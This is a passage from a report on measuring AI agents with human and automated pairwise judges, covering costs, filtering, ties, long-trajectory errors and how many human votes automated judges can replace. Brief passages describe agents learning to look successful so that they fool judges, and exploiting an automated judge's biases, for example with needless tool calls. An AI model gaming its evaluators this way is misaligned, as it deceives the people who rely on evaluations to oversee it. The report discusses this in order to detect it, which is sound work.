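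Asking about the outcome and the manner separately also helps. *RoboArena* does this by collecting a progress score as well as a preference, and recommends reporting both rankings. A form for other agents could ask whether each one completed the task, then which worked in the better way. If a judge says that only the left agent succeeded but prefers the right one, the analyst can check the judge's reason. The left agent may have taken a dangerous shortcut, or the right one may just have been more pleasant to watch.

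Separate questions won't reveal a failure that fooled the judge. To detect these failures, the analyst needs some tasks where a program, sensor or careful expert can establish what happened. The analyst can then count how often judges preferred the agent that failed in pairs where exactly one succeeded. Repeating the count as training continues is especially useful. If judges choose the failed attempt in 5% of these pairs at first and in 20% later, the agent is probably getting better at looking successful.

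## What do human comparisons cost, and how much can automated judges take over?

Repeating such a count throughout training means paying people for every round. For BEDD, Milani and colleagues spent $14,849 on 3,049 comparisons, or about $4.87 each. Those comparisons produced 27,905 answers, at $0.53 per answer. The price per answer makes dense comparisons look cheaper than they are, because nine answers from one judge overlap. If the nine carry as much information about overall quality as 1.8 independent answers, as in the earlier illustration, each independent answer cost about $2.70.

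The researchers paid $3.75 per form, intending a rate of $15 an hour, because they expected each form to take 15 minutes. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. At the intended rate, a form would have cost $1.28. Timing 30 forms in a pilot could have cut the payments by about two thirds, although the higher pay may have attracted better workers. Payments for the forms come to about $11,400. The other $3,400 presumably went on Amazon's fees and on bonuses for workers who helped fix problems with the form.

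A fixed payment also encourages workers to rush, since those who skip through the videos earn more per hour. Times varied widely. On the cave task, they averaged 300 seconds, with a spread of 271 seconds.

### What drives the price

The cost of judging a pair is the number of judges multiplied by the time each one takes and by their hourly pay. Experts are paid more per hour, and long tasks take more time to judge.

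No study seems to have published the cost of having experts compare full records of long agent runs. The closest figures are in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which professionals compared finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average to complete. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, which costs $86 at the median wage for the occupation. The researchers note that people this experienced probably cost more.

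The last column shows the price of 385 judgements, enough to measure an even win rate to within five percentage points if they are independent:

| Study | What the judge compares | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement | Cost of 385 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Two short driving clips, with safety questions | 7.88 seconds | $0.03 (assuming $15 an hour) | $13 |
| Chang and colleagues | Two customer-service conversations | – | $0.67 | $257 |
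| Milani and colleagues | Two Minecraft videos, with about nine questions | 5.12 minutes | $4.87 | $1,875 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Two pieces of professional work | 109 minutes | $86 | $33,110 |

The $0.67 per judgement comes from PADMÉ, where each judge received $50 for 75 pairs. With three judges per pair, a majority label cost $2. The $50 was a stipend for colleagues, so outside engineers would probably charge more.

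For GDPval, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. They would cost about $94,000 if each took one hour, and about $170,000 if each took the full 109 minutes.

Reading the agent's trajectory would add to this. Annotators for OSWorld-Pro needed 5 to 20 hours to label every step of a computer task, which would cost roughly $240 to $950 at the same wage. Choosing between two runs should be quicker than labelling every step, but an expert could still spend hours on it.

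### Spending less on people

Reusing agents that people have already rated can save money. BEDD includes videos of 17 players, and its software can add a new agent to the comparisons. Each player took part in about 359 comparisons, so rating a new agent as thoroughly would cost about $1,750 instead of $14,849.

Old ratings can go out of date. New judges may care about different things from the judges of 2022, and developers can practise on the test worlds because the list is public. If a new agent beats every old program, the votes can't show how much better it is. Patwardhan and colleagues, who compare models' work with human work, suggest replacing the human work with that of stronger models over time. An evaluator who reuses old ratings should have new judges repeat some of the old comparisons, to check that people still agree with the original results.

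Choosing informative pairs can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. If one agent has a probability p of winning, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 when one agent wins 95% of the time, so the even match provides about five times as much information. BEDD's software chose pairs on a similar principle.

But judges disagree most on close pairs. Raw win rates also become misleading, because strong agents mostly meet strong opponents. And with few comparisons between agents of very different strength, an analyst can't easily check whether a single scale fits the results.

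The benefit of selecting pairs instead of sampling them at random is less certain when the comparisons train a reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that favouring pairs on which their reward models disagreed made training worse on some tasks. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried alternatives to random sampling for DROPJ and found no significant advantage.

In DROPJ, a person drives in the simulator for a few minutes, and a judge then answers all the questions in one batch. This also saves the judge's time compared with some earlier methods, which create new clips after each round of answers and need the judge to stay available while the computer works. However, the trained agent may later do something that none of the clips showed, as happened in Pong when Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start.

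Stopping vote collection early saves money when one agent is clearly better, but it can produce false winners. Suppose two agents are equally good, and an analyst checks the votes at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference (p < 0.05). The analyst will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time instead of 5%, and about 25% of the time with 20 checks. Requiring p < 0.016 at each of five checks brings the error rate back to about 5%. Even then, the winner's lead will look too large on average, because the analyst stops when the votes happen to favour that agent.

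### Making test pairs without people

Automated judges are far cheaper, but an evaluator has to know whether to trust them. Checking them against people brings back the cost of human judgement. Chang and colleagues designed PADMÉ to avoid this by creating pairs in which one agent should be better:

1. They combined 375 customer-service tasks with three criteria, such as friendliness, which gave 1,125 combinations.
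2. For each combination, a language model wrote the hidden instructions for bad, acceptable and good behaviour. It left out the customer's details, so that a good instruction wouldn't also help the agent by supplying extra facts.
3. The agent made two attempts under different instructions, and the one with the better instruction became the intended winner.
4. Two models checked the pair in turn without seeing the instructions. If either preferred the other attempt, the software rejected the pair.
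5. After a rejection, the agent tried again, up to two more times.
6. The automated judge under test scored each trajectory separately from 0 to 1. It passed if it gave the intended winner the higher score.

This produced 1,000 pairs, 770 of them on the first attempt. The total cost was $23.63, or $0.024 per pair, most of it for running the agents. Without discounts for repeated text, the total would have been $56.43.

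The $0.024 is the cost of making a pair, not of judging one. The filter models made 2,879 comparisons for $2.27, or less than a tenth of a cent each. A human judgement in the same study cost more than 800 times as much.

The first filter alone raised the human majority's match with the intended winners from 73% to 84.2%, and the second raised it only to 85%. The first removed 36 of the 150 pairs that people had judged, and the majority had chosen the intended winner in only 14 of those 36. The second removed ten more, but the majority had chosen the intended winner in eight of them. Filtering helped most on clarity, where the match rose from 62% to 81%, though only about half of the clarity pairs remained.

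The program that checks the company's records provides some independent support. It scored the intended winner higher in 49 of the 58 task-resolution pairs where its two scores differed.

### Scores that tie

Chang and colleagues tested 25 models as automated judges. The share of pairs in which the intended winner got the higher score ranged from 36.8% to 85.1%. Ties count as failures, and the last column shows what happens if each tie counts as half a success instead:

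| Automated judge | Intended winner scored higher | Tied | With ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7% | 4.9% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 27.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 65.3% |

Qwen3-4B gave both trajectories the same score in more than half of the pairs, so it appears to do worse than chance. When its scores differed, it scored the intended winner higher about 85% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's nine-point lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash disappears when ties count as half correct.

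Counting ties as failures makes sense if the automated judge will score single trajectories, because equal scores don't help an evaluator choose. But a model that often ties may still pick the better trajectory when shown both. Lenient models did worse, perhaps because they gave both trajectories scores close to 1. Claude Opus 5's scores averaged 0.32 and Qwen3-4B's averaged 0.80.

The models did best on friendliness, at 79.5% on average, and worst on clarity, at 62.0%. They also did worse at distinguishing good behaviour from acceptable behaviour (63.4%) than acceptable from bad (73.2%), and choosing between two competent agents depends on the harder distinction.

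### Why 85% is not accuracy against people

These scores measure agreement with the instructions, not with human judges. On the filtered pairs that people judged, the human majority chose the intended winner 84.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5, which scored 85.1%, could therefore agree with the human majority on anywhere from about 70% to 95% of pairs. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether the majority chose the intended winner, the figure is about 74%.

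Even this calculation assumes that the human sample represents the full dataset. The human judges saw only pairs from first attempts, but 230 of the 1,000 final pairs came from retries. The filters also removed pairs on which the filter models disagreed with the label, which could favour automated judges that make the same mistakes as those models. The two filter models scored 80.5% and 62.4% in the final test, so being used as a filter doesn't guarantee a high score.

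PADMÉ is therefore a cheap way to reject weak automated judges, but evaluators still have to collect human choices to find out how well a strong judge predicts them.

### Long and misleading trajectories

Wang and colleagues tested automated judges on the trajectory pairs in Plan-RewardBench. The best model, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy across seven groups of tasks, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 was best at recognising a proper refusal of an unsafe request (84.8%), but scored only 45.8% on difficult planning tasks with several rounds of conversation.

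Accuracy fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and several judges did worse than guessing. These models are mostly from 2025, and newer ones may handle long records better. The kinds of mistake are still worth checking for:

- preferring an agent that made needless tool calls to one that simply answered the question
- giving credit for repeating a failed action without changing anything
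- overlooking that the user had changed the request partway through

An agent trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to make pointless tool calls. More automated comparisons would not help, because they would contain the same bias.

### Looking at a website and using it

An automated judge may also be more accurate with better evidence. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi and colleagues tested this on the 6,858 website votes in Arena Webdev Preferences. The model GPT-5.6 Luna tried out each website in up to 30 steps, such as clicking a button or holding down a key. A judge then received the code, a screenshot of the opening page and the record of what happened, and predicted which website the user had preferred.

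With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the results were:

| Evidence | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, screenshot and interaction | 69.1% |

Looking at the page accounts for two points of the gain, and using it accounts for another 1.5 points, or about 100 votes. Neither kind of evidence made a significant difference when GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. Chi and colleagues suspect that Luna is good at reading code but makes poor use of images.

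They also trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes. Adding interaction raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 70.2%. Elsewhere they report 70.8% for their best version. The figures probably differ because they trained versions with different amounts of code.

Interaction helped most with simulations and games, where a screenshot leaves out the most. Across the seven types of website and four judging set-ups, interaction was significantly better than the screenshot in 14 of 28 cases, significantly worse in one, and not significantly different in the other 13.

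A separate experiment on games suggests that most of the benefit comes from showing how the game changes. A reward model given only the first frame predicted 64.4% of votes. This rose to 67.8% with four frames, covering less than a second, and to 69.3% with 26 frames. Using sharper screenshots or adding a written account of the actions made almost no difference.

The quality of the interaction also affects accuracy. When Chi and colleagues replaced the recordings with ones from a weaker model, accuracy on games dropped by about three points. But better interaction costs more, because the model must look at the screen again after every action. They call cost one of the biggest bottlenecks, and chose GPT-5.6 Luna for most of their experiments because of its price.

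For comparison, the users spent an average of 230 seconds before voting, or about 438 hours in total. At $15 an hour, that time would have cost about $6,600. The website got it for free, but it still had to pay to run the agents.

### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

How good an accuracy of 70% is depends on how much users agree, because no judge could predict every vote. Suppose that in every pair of websites, 75% of users prefer the same one. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will match a single user's vote 75% of the time, while another user will match it only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). An automated judge at 70% would then be close to the limit and better than a typical person. If 90% of users agreed on every pair, the limit would be 90% and another user would reach 82%, so the same judge would be far below both.

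Chi and colleagues' accuracy figures can't distinguish these cases, because they compare each prediction with one user's vote. Having several people vote on the same few hundred pairs would give an estimate of the limit.

In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated judge agreed with experts 66% of the time. If we ignore ties, the best possible automated judge would agree with an individual expert between 71% and 82% of the time. The figure is 71% if every pair is either obvious or a pure guess, and 82% if all pairs are equally difficult. The automated judge agreed with experts almost as often as they agreed with each other, but it could still improve. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

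### How many human votes an automated judge can save

An evaluator can combine human and automated judges by having the automated judge compare every pair and people compare a random sample. Suppose people prefer agent A in 53% of 400 sampled pairs. The automated judge prefers A in 60% of the same pairs, but in only 58% of all 10,000 pairs. The sample apparently contained slightly too many pairs that favour A, so the evaluator should lower the human figure a little.

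The best adjustment depends on how often the automated judge matches a human vote. If it does so with probability m and both kinds of vote split about evenly, their correlation is 2m − 1. With m at 70% the correlation is 0.4, so the evaluator lowers 53% by 0.4 × 2, to 52.2%. For the same precision, the share of human comparisons that this method saves is at most (2m − 1)²:

| Match with single human votes | Human comparisons saved |
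|---|---|
| 66% | 10% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

At today's accuracy on websites, an automated judge would replace only about one in six human votes. Human disagreement also limits how many votes a judge can replace. With GDPval's experts, even a judge at the 82% accuracy limit would replace only about 42% of human votes.

An evaluator could save much more by using only an automated judge, but would then have no way to detect the judge's biases. Suppose people prefer agent A 55% of the time, but the judge is biased towards longer answers and picks B 53% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the confidence interval is only one percentage point either side, so the evaluator would confidently choose the wrong agent.

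### Which uses still need people

Automated judges are most useful where their mistakes do little harm or someone can check their verdicts. During development, for example, they can find obvious faults quickly. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna repair broken features in games and check its own repairs. Within five attempts, it fixed 75.5% of the features when it could play the games and 55.4% when it could only read the code. A stronger model decided which repairs had worked, but it misses some broken features, so the true rates may be lower.

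People are still needed for the final ranking when the question is what people prefer. Milani and colleagues suggest using automated evaluation for quick feedback before that stage. People also have to judge agents trained on an automated judge's scores, because those agents may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. New criteria also have to be checked by people. An automated judge can apply a definition of a beautiful waterfall, but only people can say whether the definition matches what they find beautiful.
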